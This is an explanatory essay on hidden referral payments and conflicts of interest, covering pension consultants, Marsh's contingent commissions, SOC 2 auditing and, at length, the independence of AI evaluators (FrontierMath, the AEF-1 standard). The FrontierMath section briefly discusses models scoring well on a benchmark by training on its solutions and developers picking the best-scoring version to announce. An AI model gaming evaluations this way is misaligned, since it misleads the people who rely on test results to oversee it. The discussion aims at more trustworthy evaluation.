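A referral tie is a payment or favour that an adviser receives for sending a client to another firm. A company's pension fund, for example, has to choose among hundreds of investment firms, called money managers. Its trustees may lack the financial training to judge them alone, so they hire a consultant to draw up a shortlist. One of the managers also pays the consultant, perhaps through a commission or by buying the consultant's software. The trustees never see this payment, so they treat the shortlist as impartial. When two managers look about equally good, the consultant comes to favour the one that pays.

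The fund can end up bearing the cost of these payments. Suppose a fund with $100 million pays its consultant $100,000 a year. Manager A would charge 0.5% of the fund, or $500,000 a year. Manager B is just as skilled, charges 0.6%, and spends $50,000 a year on the consultant's conferences. If the consultant recommends B, the fund pays an extra $100,000 a year. B passes half of that to the consultant and keeps the rest. The advice really costs the fund $200,000 a year, twice what the trustees think.

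Manager A now has a reason to pay too. Cutting its fee would not benefit the consultant, so buying conference places works better. Once several managers do this, managers have to pay the consultant to be considered, and they compete for the consultant's goodwill instead of the client's.

As in auditing, the bias can be unconscious, because a consultant who meets B's staff at every conference may sincerely come to think more highly of them. There is also a reasonable argument for earning money on both sides, since income from managers lets a consultant charge pension funds less, but a fund can weigh that trade-off only if it knows about the arrangement.

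### American pension consultants

Besides choosing managers, pension consultants help funds set investment goals, divide their money between kinds of asset and monitor results. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, examined 24 consulting firms and described this work in their *Staff Report Concerning Examinations of Select Pension Consultants* (2005). They chose the firms by judgement to cover different sizes and places, so the results don't show how common any practice was across the trade, which had more than 1,800 registered firms.

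The SEC (2005) reported that more than half of the 24 pension consultants also sold products or services to money managers. In *Defined Benefit Pensions* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ten sold managers software for analysing their investments, and that thirteen ran conferences that pension clients could usually attend free, while managers often had to pay.

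In arrangements that were harder to follow, a consultant might persuade a pension fund to have its manager trade shares through a broker affiliated with the consultant. Part of the commission on each trade counted towards the consultant's fee. The fund received no bill, so it didn't always know when it had paid the full fee, and the consultant could collect more than agreed. The fund might also get worse prices on its trades because its manager could no longer choose the best broker.

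American law already required registered advisers to tell clients about conflicts like these. But consultants typically did not tell pension plans about payments from managers they might recommend, according to the SEC staff report as quoted in the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. SEC staff considered the failures of 13 firms serious. Many consultants also believed they were not fiduciaries, people legally required to put a client's interests first.

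Wilshire Associates, a large consultant that sold software to fund managers, told the Los Angeles Times for *SEC Is Probing Pension Conflicts* that it had thought its disclosure was sufficient and was adopting the SEC's suggestions. Mercer, another large consultant, denied that managers paid it to recommend them, according to Financial Planning's *SEC Suspects Kickbacks to Retirement Consultants*. The SEC had asked Mercer about business that went to the fund manager Putnam. Mercer and Putnam both belonged to Marsh & McLennan, so the group could gain from that business even if Putnam paid Mercer nothing.

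### What the conflicts cost pension funds

GAO tried to measure the harm, which SEC staff had not attempted. It matched the 24 consultants to 1,111 pension plans and calculated the plans' returns from their annual government filings for 2000 to 2004.

| Consultants the plan used | Plans | Average yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Only firms that had not disclosed significant conflicts | 983 | 3.2% |
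| Firms of both kinds | 89 | 4.2% |
| Only firms with lesser disclosure problems or none | 39 | 4.5% |

GAO then checked whether market conditions or the plans' own circumstances could explain the gap. Its basic equation was

return = *q* + *b* × (market and plan conditions) + *d* × conflict + error,

where "conflict" is 1 for plans that used only the first kind of consultant and 0 for the rest. The number *d* is the difference in return that remains once the equation has allowed for the other factors. GAO ran twelve versions, and ten of them put *d* between −1.2 and −1.4 percentage points. A gap of 1.3 points would cost the average plan in the first group, with assets of about $155 million, roughly $2 million a year.

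GAO said that this did not prove that the conflicts lowered returns. The comparison depends on 39 plans, against 983 in the other group, so a few bad consultants could have produced the whole effect. The model also doesn't include how each plan divided its money between shares and bonds. Share prices fell sharply early in the period, so a plan that held more shares would have done worse whoever advised it.

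GAO tried to account for hidden differences between plans by giving each plan its own baseline. Ordinarily *d* can't be estimated this way, because no plan's conflict status changed during the five years, so the baselines absorb the effect. GAO used a new three-stage procedure to estimate it anyway. Econometricians, including William Greene, later showed that the procedure doesn't protect estimates of this kind from hidden differences, so these versions of the analysis add less support than they seem to. When GAO gave the 89 mixed plans their own term in one version, the chance of seeing such a gap by luck rose to about 6%, just above the usual 5% cut-off.

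The Department of Labor, which enforces pension law, objected that nobody had peer-reviewed the method and that the returns were estimates. The two congressmen who had commissioned the study still announced that undisclosed conflicts "reduce" returns, according to a complaint in PLANADVISER's *IMHO*.

The 1.3-point gap is also suspiciously large, and some of it probably has another cause. Pension plans of this size usually pay managers well under 1% of assets a year, so higher fees alone could hardly explain it, and most of it would have to come from choosing worse managers. The study supports the view that the conflicts may have been expensive, but it is far weaker evidence than the randomised trial in Gujarat.

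The trustees of a single fund had even less evidence. Yearly returns in GAO's sample had a standard deviation of 11.6 points. With that much variation, a fund would need more than 300 years of results for a gap of 1.3 points to reach two standard errors. Comparing the fund with a market index would remove much of the variation, but even if the standard deviation fell to 3 points, the trustees would need about 21 years of results. US Airways and United Airlines both used consultants with business arrangements of the kind that worried the SEC, but US Airways' plans beat all the benchmarks GAO chose, while United's fell short of most. Experts told GAO that only a detailed forensic audit could establish whether a conflict had harmed a particular plan.

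### Marsh and the insurers

The facts were clearer in the insurance case. Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, was another Marsh & McLennan company. Businesses and public bodies such as school districts hired it to find them suitable cover at a good price. Insurers paid Marsh the normal commission on each policy it placed, plus contingent commissions that depended on how much business Marsh sent them or how profitable that business was. Marsh described the extra payments as compensation for "market services", according to Insurance Journal (2004). The New York Attorney General put the total for 2003 at about $800 million.

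On 14 October 2004 New York's Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, sued Marsh, alleging that it steered clients to the insurers with the most lucrative agreements and collected fake bids to hide this, as Insurance Journal's *New York AG Sues Marsh Over Contingent Commissions* (2004) reported. To rig a bid, Marsh decided which insurer should win a client's business and asked others to quote deliberately high prices. The client saw several seemingly competing offers and chose the cheapest, which was the one Marsh had already picked.

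Insurers had reason to cooperate because Marsh controlled access to so many customers. According to the complaint, one insurance executive's notes recorded a threat by Marsh to "kill" his company unless it came up with the right number (Insurance Journal, *Complete Text of N.Y. AG's Complaint Available Online*, 2004). School districts began to wonder whether they were among the victims (Trotter, *N.Y. Insurance Suit Catches Attention Of School Districts*, 2004). Two executives of the insurer AIG pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and Marsh & McLennan's shares lost about 24% of their value (PLANSPONSOR, *Spitzer Takes On Contingent Commissions*, 2004).

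Marsh settled within four months. Under the New York Attorney General's *Agreement Between the Attorney General of the State of New York* (2005), it paid $850 million over four years into a fund for American clients whose policies had earned it contingent payments between 2001 and 2004. None of the money counted as a fine, and clients who took a share gave up their related claims against the company. Marsh neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it issued an apology stating that certain employees had "unlawfully deceived their customers" and calling their conduct "shameful".

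The agreement also limited Marsh's pay to a fee from the client, a percentage commission fixed when the client bought the policy, or both. Before completing a purchase, Marsh had to disclose any commission in dollars or as a percentage and get the client's written consent. It also had to show the client every quote it had asked for and received. The agreement banned contingent payments and payments from insurers for a place on the list of bidders. A committee of the parent company's board would monitor compliance, and the state insurance regulator would examine Marsh every year for five years at Marsh's expense.

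In September 2005 New York prosecutors charged eight former Marsh managers over the alleged bid-rigging (Investment Executive, *Former Marsh Inc. executives charged with bid rigging in New York*). The parent company's chief executive stressed that the charges were against individuals from one unit, not the company (Insurance Journal, *N.Y. AG Spitzer Indicts Former Marsh Execs for Roles in Bid*, 2005). A judge convicted two of the managers in 2008 but threw out both convictions in 2010.

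By the time Marsh settled, it and other large brokers had stopped taking contingent commissions, though trade associations still denied that the payments created a conflict, according to Canadian Underwriter (2005). Two of Marsh's biggest rivals, Aon and Willis, reached similar settlements that year. But the bans applied only to brokers that had settled, and smaller competitors kept collecting the commissions. In 2010 New York released the large brokers from the ban. A state regulation that took effect the next year was much weaker than the 2005 terms. It required brokers to tell clients that they might receive pay from insurers, but to give details of the amounts only to clients who asked.

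The economists David Cummins and Neil Doherty defended contingent commissions in *The Economics of Insurance Intermediaries* (2006). They argued that a broker who shares in an insurer's profits has a reason to describe clients' risks honestly to the insurer, which can then offer lower-risk clients better prices. This may well be true of payments tied to profit, but it's harder to argue for payments tied to volume, and it doesn't excuse fake bids.

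### Compliance software and its auditors

A young software company that wants to sell to banks or hospitals usually has to show that it looks after their data. In the United States it often does so with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. The more demanding type covers how the controls worked over a period of months. The software company pays for the report, but the bank or hospital relies on it.

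Preparing for one of these audits takes a lot of tedious work, and compliance-software firms sell tools to reduce it. The software connects to a company's systems, collects evidence such as lists of who has access to what, and supplies templates for security policies. Many of these firms also introduce the customer to an auditor, sometimes as part of a package. Customers like the introduction because they don't know which auditor to choose.

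The auditor may pay the software firm for the introduction, but the arrangement can bias the auditor's judgement even without payment, because the supply of customers is itself valuable. Suppose an auditor has 250 clients, 200 of whom came through one software firm. That firm's goodwill then determines 80% of the auditor's income, even though the auditor appears to have the size and diverse client base that DeAngelo thought would let it be honest. The software firm wants its customers to get their reports quickly, and it can send the next batch to a quicker auditor.

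Under their professional institute's code of conduct, American accountants who pay a referral fee to obtain a client must tell the client. But nobody has to tell a bank that reads the accountant's report, and the code doesn't bind software firms.

In March 2026 an anonymous article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accused the AI start-up Delve of producing fake evidence and of writing audit conclusions that auditors then rubber-stamped. Two former MIT students had founded the company to automate compliance work, and it had reached a valuation of $300 million. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarised the allegations, including that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence that anyone had tested the response to a security incident. If the claims were accurate,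 hundreds of companies might be relying on reports that didn't reflect real testing.

Delve denied the accusations, saying that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, quietly dropped it. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that three customers were moving to rival services. The allegations remain unproven, and neither step is proof, since investors and customers also leave companies to protect their own reputations.

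Fabricating evidence would be much worse than taking a referral payment, but the case still bears on referrals because an auditor who relies on one platform for customers would find it hard to question the evidence that platform collects. Even if Delve's account is entirely right, the division of responsibility is awkward, because the auditor answers for the opinion while a company outside the auditing profession prepares much of what the auditor reviews.

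### Why the hidden payments did so much harm

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because people in finance knew that bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies, and the ratings still went badly wrong before 2008. But secrecy made matters worse in pensions and insurance, because clients who didn't know about the payments had no reason to ask questions. The labels on the payments also helped to hide their purpose. A trustee who somehow saw a manager's accounts would have found a software licence or a conference fee, and a Marsh client would have found "market services".

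The clients also had no easy way to find out that the advice was poor. A pension fund that earns 3% can't tell whether better advice would have earned it 4%. Insurance clients had one check, which was to compare prices, and Marsh's alleged fake bids took it away. A bank that relies on a bad SOC 2 report may not find out for years, and then only if hackers get in. AI evaluation has a similar problem because a model that an evaluator wrongly passes may behave well for most users for a long time.

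A single gift might sway one decision, but a payment that rises with the volume of business affects every recommendation and gives the adviser's managers a reason to push their staff. Marsh's agreements worked this way. The pension consultants' income was less tightly linked to their advice, since a money manager could buy software and never get a recommendation. This may partly explain why the SEC's findings led mainly to better disclosure, while the Marsh case led to a payment of $850 million.

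The practice also spread because the advisers stood between the firms and their customers. An insurer that refused to pay risked losing access to Marsh's clients. Brokers and insurers knew about the payments, but those that gained from them had little reason to speak up, and those that lost could expect retaliation. The practice became public only when a prosecutor with the power to demand documents investigated it.

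### Disclosure, bans and separation

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to impose, and regulators usually try it first. The Labor Department's guidance, *Selecting and Monitoring Pension Consultants*, lists questions for trustees to ask, including what percentage of a consultant's clients use managers who pay the consultant fees. These questions help trustees who know to ask them and can recognize an evasive answer. The law already required disclosure before 2005, but many consultants ignored the requirement. Late in 2005, SEC staff went back to the firms they had examined and found that most had improved their disclosures and put barriers between their advisory and sales staff. But the improvement may have come from the inspections rather than the rule, and the SEC couldn't examine every firm.

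Disclosure can also backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested its effects in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins seen only from a distance, with advice from other volunteers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 when the guessers were told about the payment. The guessers discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than when the payment was not disclosed. One explanation is that the advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned. The size of the effect may not carry over from students guessing at coins to professional trustees, who may get several opinions and can fire an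 adviser.

Britain went further with the Retail Distribution Review, a set of rules that took effect at the end of 2012. Financial advisers could no longer take commission from the providers of new investment products they recommended to the public, and had to agree a fee with the client instead. Europe Economics, a consultancy that the regulator hired to review the results in 2014, found that sales had fallen for products that used to pay high commission and risen for those that had paid little or none. This is what one would expect if commission had been distorting the advice.

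The ban also had drawbacks. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, though stricter qualification rules introduced at the same time drove some of them out. By 2014–15 people bought about two-thirds of retail investment products without advice, compared with around 40% three years before, according to the official Financial Advice Market Review (2016). The ban explains only part of this change, because online investing was also growing. But people with small savings, who had never noticed what they were paying for advice, were often unwilling to pay an open fee of several hundred pounds. The same could happen in AI evaluation if a ban on hidden income made honest assessments look expensive beside cheap ones.

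Separation means stopping the same firm from giving advice and then judging the result. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, a certification body may not offer consultancy on the kind of management system it certifies. It also may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must normally wait at least two years before certifying that client. The standard also mentions commissions for referring new clients as a possible threat to impartiality.

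There is little evidence on how well the separation rule works, and no before-and-after study like the one on the British commission ban. A certification body can obey the rule and still depend on a consultant who sends it most of its clients. The standard also doesn't cover SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue under their own rules.

A ban on commission removes payments such as Marsh's if it covers the whole trade and not only the firms that were caught. It does much less about a software platform that rewards auditors by sending them customers. Fixing that would require the customer, or preferably the bank that relies on the report, to choose the auditor, and the auditor to publish how much of its work comes from each source. A waiting period is harder to apply in AI evaluation than in ordinary certification, because so few teams can test a frontier model that a two-year wait for anyone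 who had advised its developer might leave nobody competent to do it.

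## Evaluators' ties to AI companies and the rules for disclosing them

AI evaluation has also had a case of undisclosed payment, though nobody has shown that the payment changed a result. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The problems were unpublished, so no model should have seen the answers in training. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, and the public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

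### FrontierMath

A contractor for Epoch complained about the secrecy a month later on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI researchers. In the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the contractor pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. Epoch had also not made clear to the mathematicians who wrote the problems where the money came from. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and most believed only Epoch would use their work.

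Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out Epoch's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

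OpenAI and Epoch were both responsible for the secrecy. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, asked before the November announcement, and received it only in time for the launch of o3. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. The December announcement covered only the funding, and Epoch did not explain OpenAI's ownership and access until January, after the complaint.

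The access mattered more than the money, because a company that has the solutions can train a model on them, which lets the model score well through memorization. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to do this. A company can also gain from a test without training on it, by using the test to choose which version of a model to announce. Suppose ten versions would each solve 20% of such problems in the long run. On a test of 300 problems, chance alone would shift each score by two or three percentage points, and the best of the ten would typically get about 23.5%. That advantage is real but far too small to explain a jump from 2% to 25%.

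Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to a set of 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model did much worse on those than on the other 250, readers would have reason to suspect that it had seen the answers. The check is fairly weak because the set is small. For a model that scores around 25%, the gap would have to reach about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI would also still have the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

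When Epoch tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch offered innocent explanations for the difference from OpenAI's December result. OpenAI might have spent more computing power on each problem, it had used an earlier set of problems, and the released model was not identical to the one it had demonstrated. None of this proves that OpenAI misused its access, and Epoch did publish a score that was awkward for its funder. The proven influence is only that OpenAI's contract barred Epoch for six weeks from telling the public who had paid for its test, and that OpenAI then used the test to advertise a product.

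Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to announce sponsors and their rights from the outset. It did not promise to stop taking industry money, and OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems. Epoch said it had approached several possible funders before its agreement with OpenAI. It reportedly paid mathematicians about $300 to $1,000 per problem, which would come to $90,000 to $300,000 for 300 problems, not counting staff and checking. A foundation could have afforded that, but none had paid for it. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded the pilot and later joined Meta's AI leadership in 2025, so a donor with no obvious stake in a developer can acquire one later.

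### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum released its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, after the FrontierMath dispute. The first version is dated 4 December 2025. Conrad Stosz of Transluce was the lead author, and his co-authors included Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. METR (2025) listed its staff's contribution among the year's achievements. The document is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation.

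*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions on access, which cover what an evaluator needs to do competent work. At a minimum, evaluators need open-ended query access, meaning they can put any question to the system. Ideally they can also examine the model's internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. The evaluator, not the developer, decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. The transparency conditions require evaluators to explain their methods so readers can judge the work.

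Clause 2.2, one of the clauses on independence, reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is normally the developer. Because the clause covers only control, it would not ordinarily rule out a developer owning 5% of an evaluator or giving it free use of models.

Clause 2.4 deals with weaker ties: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." One of its numbered parts covers ownership, including shares in the evaluator held by the developer's competitors. Another covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. AEF-1 also covers shares in AI companies that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly.

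Under the two clauses, control disqualifies an evaluator, while a conflict of interest only has to be declared, so an evaluator can have several conflicts and still meet the standard. This is reasonable in a small field, but readers must then decide how much to discount the findings, and the experiment with the jar of coins showed that people do this badly.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) cites three early adopters of its standard. Transluce applied it to an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR applied it to its *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio included it in its principles. All three organisations had staff among the authors, so their adoption is little evidence that anyone else has accepted the standard, though there is nothing improper about this because professions generally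 write their own codes. The organisations also fill in the standard's checklist about themselves.

The letter sets stricter conditions than AEF-1 for evaluators who work inside a company. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories say frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should also have funding that continues after an unflattering report. The signatories acknowledge that far more work is needed to make these conditions standard and enforce them.

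Contracts are one way to enforce disclosure rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the agreement between developer and evaluator should cover the evaluator's independence and conflicts of interest, alongside access and legal protection. Unlike a voluntary standard, a contract can be legally enforced. However, only the evaluator and the company would be parties to it, so a reader misled by an undisclosed tie would have no right to complain under it.

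Adan and colleagues make the more basic criticism that an AEF-1 checklist describes one evaluation, so a reader can't tell from it whether the evaluator could do the same work next year. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent. They also looked at joint tests by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan staff wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models.

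The paper treats a donor's grant as within an evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, because the donor can't normally take it back, but credits from an AI company as only partly within the evaluator's control, because the company may withdraw them. On this view, METR's free tokens are a tie to the companies, and checklist questions about ownership or employment would not show how much that tie matters.

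### Jobs before and after an evaluation

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 came from the computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He complained that its writers had ignored a large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of the standard's 39 references were to their own work. He argued that they had therefore left gaps that older fields closed long ago. He took his main comparisons from scientific and medical publishing. *PNAS*, the journal of the American National Academy of Sciences, requires authors to declare interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. Many medical journals use a common disclosure form that covers the previous 36 months and includes questions about consulting and speaking fees, travel, patents and shares.

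The rules for American auditors and federal officials are also useful comparisons, because both groups have to judge organisations that might later employ them.

| Tie | AEF-1 | Rules in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Current job with the developer or a direct competitor | The evaluator must declare it | Journals require disclosure |
| Earlier job or consulting work | No specific checklist question | Authors declare it for 36 or 48 months |
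| Talks about a future job | No specific checklist question | Auditors must report the talks and leave the audit; federal officials must stay out of decisions that affect the company |
| Competitor's shares in the evaluator | The evaluator must declare them | On American heart-treatment panels, experts with ties to a competing product's maker may join the discussion but not vote |
| Relatives' interests | Covers direct shareholdings of a spouse, partner or dependant | Federal officials must count the interests of a spouse and minor children, and sometimes those of other close relatives |

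Bak-Coleman illustrated the employment gap with three cases. The most striking concerns METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist entry on simultaneous employment was "No". The answer was accurate, since the evaluator did not work for Anthropic at the time. Bak-Coleman's evidence is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR apparently disclosed the talks without being specifically asked. The general duty in clause 2.4 seems to have worked, but that was because METR chose to apply it broadly.

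Luke Hewitt, the second case, consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and is a listed contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental-health report, which evaluated the same model. The third case is Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. Bak-Coleman says the report's checklist does not mention Cunningham's former job. If he left in September 2025, when he announced the move, a rule like *PNAS*'s would require him to declare that job until late 2029.

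Past employment at an AI company doesn't always make an evaluator lenient toward it. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI with a message to colleagues about a growing tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. Readers who know only that he worked there might expect him to go easy on OpenAI, but the report might lead them to expect the opposite. They would want to know about the job in either case, so a disclosure rule doesn't have to settle the direction of the bias.

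Former staff may also have legal obligations to their old employer. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI later released former staff from the agreements. An evaluator asked only about current employment would not have to disclose such an agreement, although it would restrict what they could write.

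Job talks with AI companies are harder to excuse than past jobs there, because the evaluator still has something to gain. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and an AI company offers $500,000. Over four years, the offer is worth an extra $1.2 million. METR can refuse all fees from AI companies, but that doesn't reduce the value of the job. DeAngelo's collateral also doesn't help much, since an employee who is about to leave has little stake in the firm's future.

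Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia's *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) found that credit-rating analysts tended to rate a company more generously shortly before they left to work for it. But Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) reported that investment banks were more likely to hire the Moody's analysts whose ratings had been more accurate. The prospect of a good job can therefore encourage careful work in general while still biasing an analyst in favor of one prospective employer. A rule that covers only that employer, as the auditors' rule roughly does, would remove the harm and keep most of the benefit.

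Nothing comparable exists for AI evaluators. METR's published work on Anthropic gives no sign of leniency. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on the risk from automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model offered little evidence about overall risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from that summer's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a finding that an evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out.

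In the weeks before a share sale, it is less clear which findings would please a company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. People worried about safety would see that as bad news, but an investor might see a reason to buy. Readers also can't check the estimate thoroughly, because METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. There is no evidence that the job talks influenced the estimate. But when outsiders can't see the evidence, they have to rely more on the people who did, and it matters more who those people might soon work for.

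METR's conflict-of-interest policy is broader than the AEF-1 checklist. Staff record every potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment and what each person contributed. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of this. This test avoids the kind of gaps Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1 because it can cover a job offer, a former employer or a brother's shares without listing them.

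Its weakness is that METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think. They know their colleagues and probably trust them, so they are likely to overestimate how much a stranger would trust them. The simplest remedy is to publish the list each time, with private details removed, and let outsiders decide. Evaluators who are negotiating for a job could also move to another project, as auditors do, at least until the talks end.

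### Why evaluators come from the companies they assess

Evaluators often answer these criticisms by pointing to the shortage of people who can do the work. Koivula and Tlaie observe that assessors may own shares in AI companies because much of the talent comes from those companies, and that some may later take jobs at a firm they have assessed. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where a test is likely to fail and which internal records to ask for. If a rule excluded anyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the past four years, a group as small as METR might lose some of its best people for the assessments where it needs them.

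This is a good argument against excluding former staff, but not against disclosing their history. A 48-month disclosure rule would add a few sentences to each report. There are also options between disclosure and exclusion, like the one used on heart-treatment panels. A former OpenAI employee could build the software for testing OpenAI's models, while colleagues with no such history wrote the conclusions. The organisation would then keep the former employee's expertise and lose only one vote on the conclusions.

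Someone has to check that researchers follow disclosure rules, even in medicine. José Baselga, chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, resigned in 2018 after ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that he had failed to declare millions of dollars from drug and health-care companies in dozens of articles. The reporters could check his declarations partly because American law requires drug companies to publish what they pay doctors. No equivalent law requires AI companies to publish what they pay evaluators or researchers. To check an AEF-1 declaration, an outsider has to search personal websites, staff pages and funding announcements, as Bak-Coleman did.

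### Rivals, relatives and donors

A developer's competitor could also influence an evaluator, which might make the evaluator too harsh. Clause 2.2 rules out control by the company under assessment, so OpenAI could control a firm that evaluated Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaching it. The evaluator would still have to disclose the competitor's shares.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to declare it but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, is also a major shareholder in Anthropic, so the link is somewhat closer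 than he describes.

Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether, because a few venture firms invest in many AI companies at once. But Goodfire might see confidential details of OpenAI's models, so an investor's stake in a competitor raises a question about confidentiality as well as bias. OpenAI presumably considered this before it chose Goodfire. It had more reason to protect its own interests than the company under assessment in any of the other cases.

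Bak-Coleman uses a parable to illustrate ties through relatives and friends. A founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group, funded by charitable money from their father, who also invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. None of the specific questions in the AEF-1 checklist would have revealed any of this.

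The parable deliberately combines every gap, and it is a little unfair. A founder who did all that and declared nothing would have broken the general duty in clause 2.4. AEF-1's treatment of relatives is not unusually lax either, since US criminal law on officials' conflicts also concentrates on a spouse and minor children. But federal officials have a second, wider rule about appearances. They should normally stay out of a matter, unless their agency approves, if it involves a close relative or someone who employed them within the past year and a reasonable person would question their impartiality. AEF-1 lacks this rule, but METR's policy has something like it.

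Donors' investments are the least direct of these ties and possibly the largest. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports AVERI and has paid for biosecurity work at SecureBio. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic. According to Bak-Coleman, evaluators can meet AEF-1 without disclosing that a donor has such a stake.

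He expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, as Moskovitz and Tuna reportedly have. They can't then spend the profits on themselves, but the charity's budget still depends on the company's value. If a charity held $500 million of a developer's shares, a report that lowered their price by 1% would cost it $5 million, which could exceed its grant to the evaluator.

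This connection could affect a finding only if someone at the charity noticed it and told the evaluator, or if the evaluator worried about it unprompted. Bak-Coleman documents neither. Many donors also fear a catastrophe, which would push the other way, towards alarm. But METR's ban on money from frontier AI companies and their employees, as METR describes it, would not exclude an outside investor. Publishing a list of major donors' holdings in AI companies would be easy and would settle most of the argument.

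### One network

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps and criticises the ties among the Forum's twelve member organisations, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has financed much of the research on AI risk. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the insurer AI Underwriting Company. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at a charity in the movement, and now heads Guidelight, a Forum member.

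Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of AI companies, with their investors funding charities that fund the supposedly independent inspectors. He argues that independence depends partly on whether outsiders can believe in it, and that putting a charity between investors and evaluators may not be enough to persuade them. He does not accuse anyone of changing a finding.

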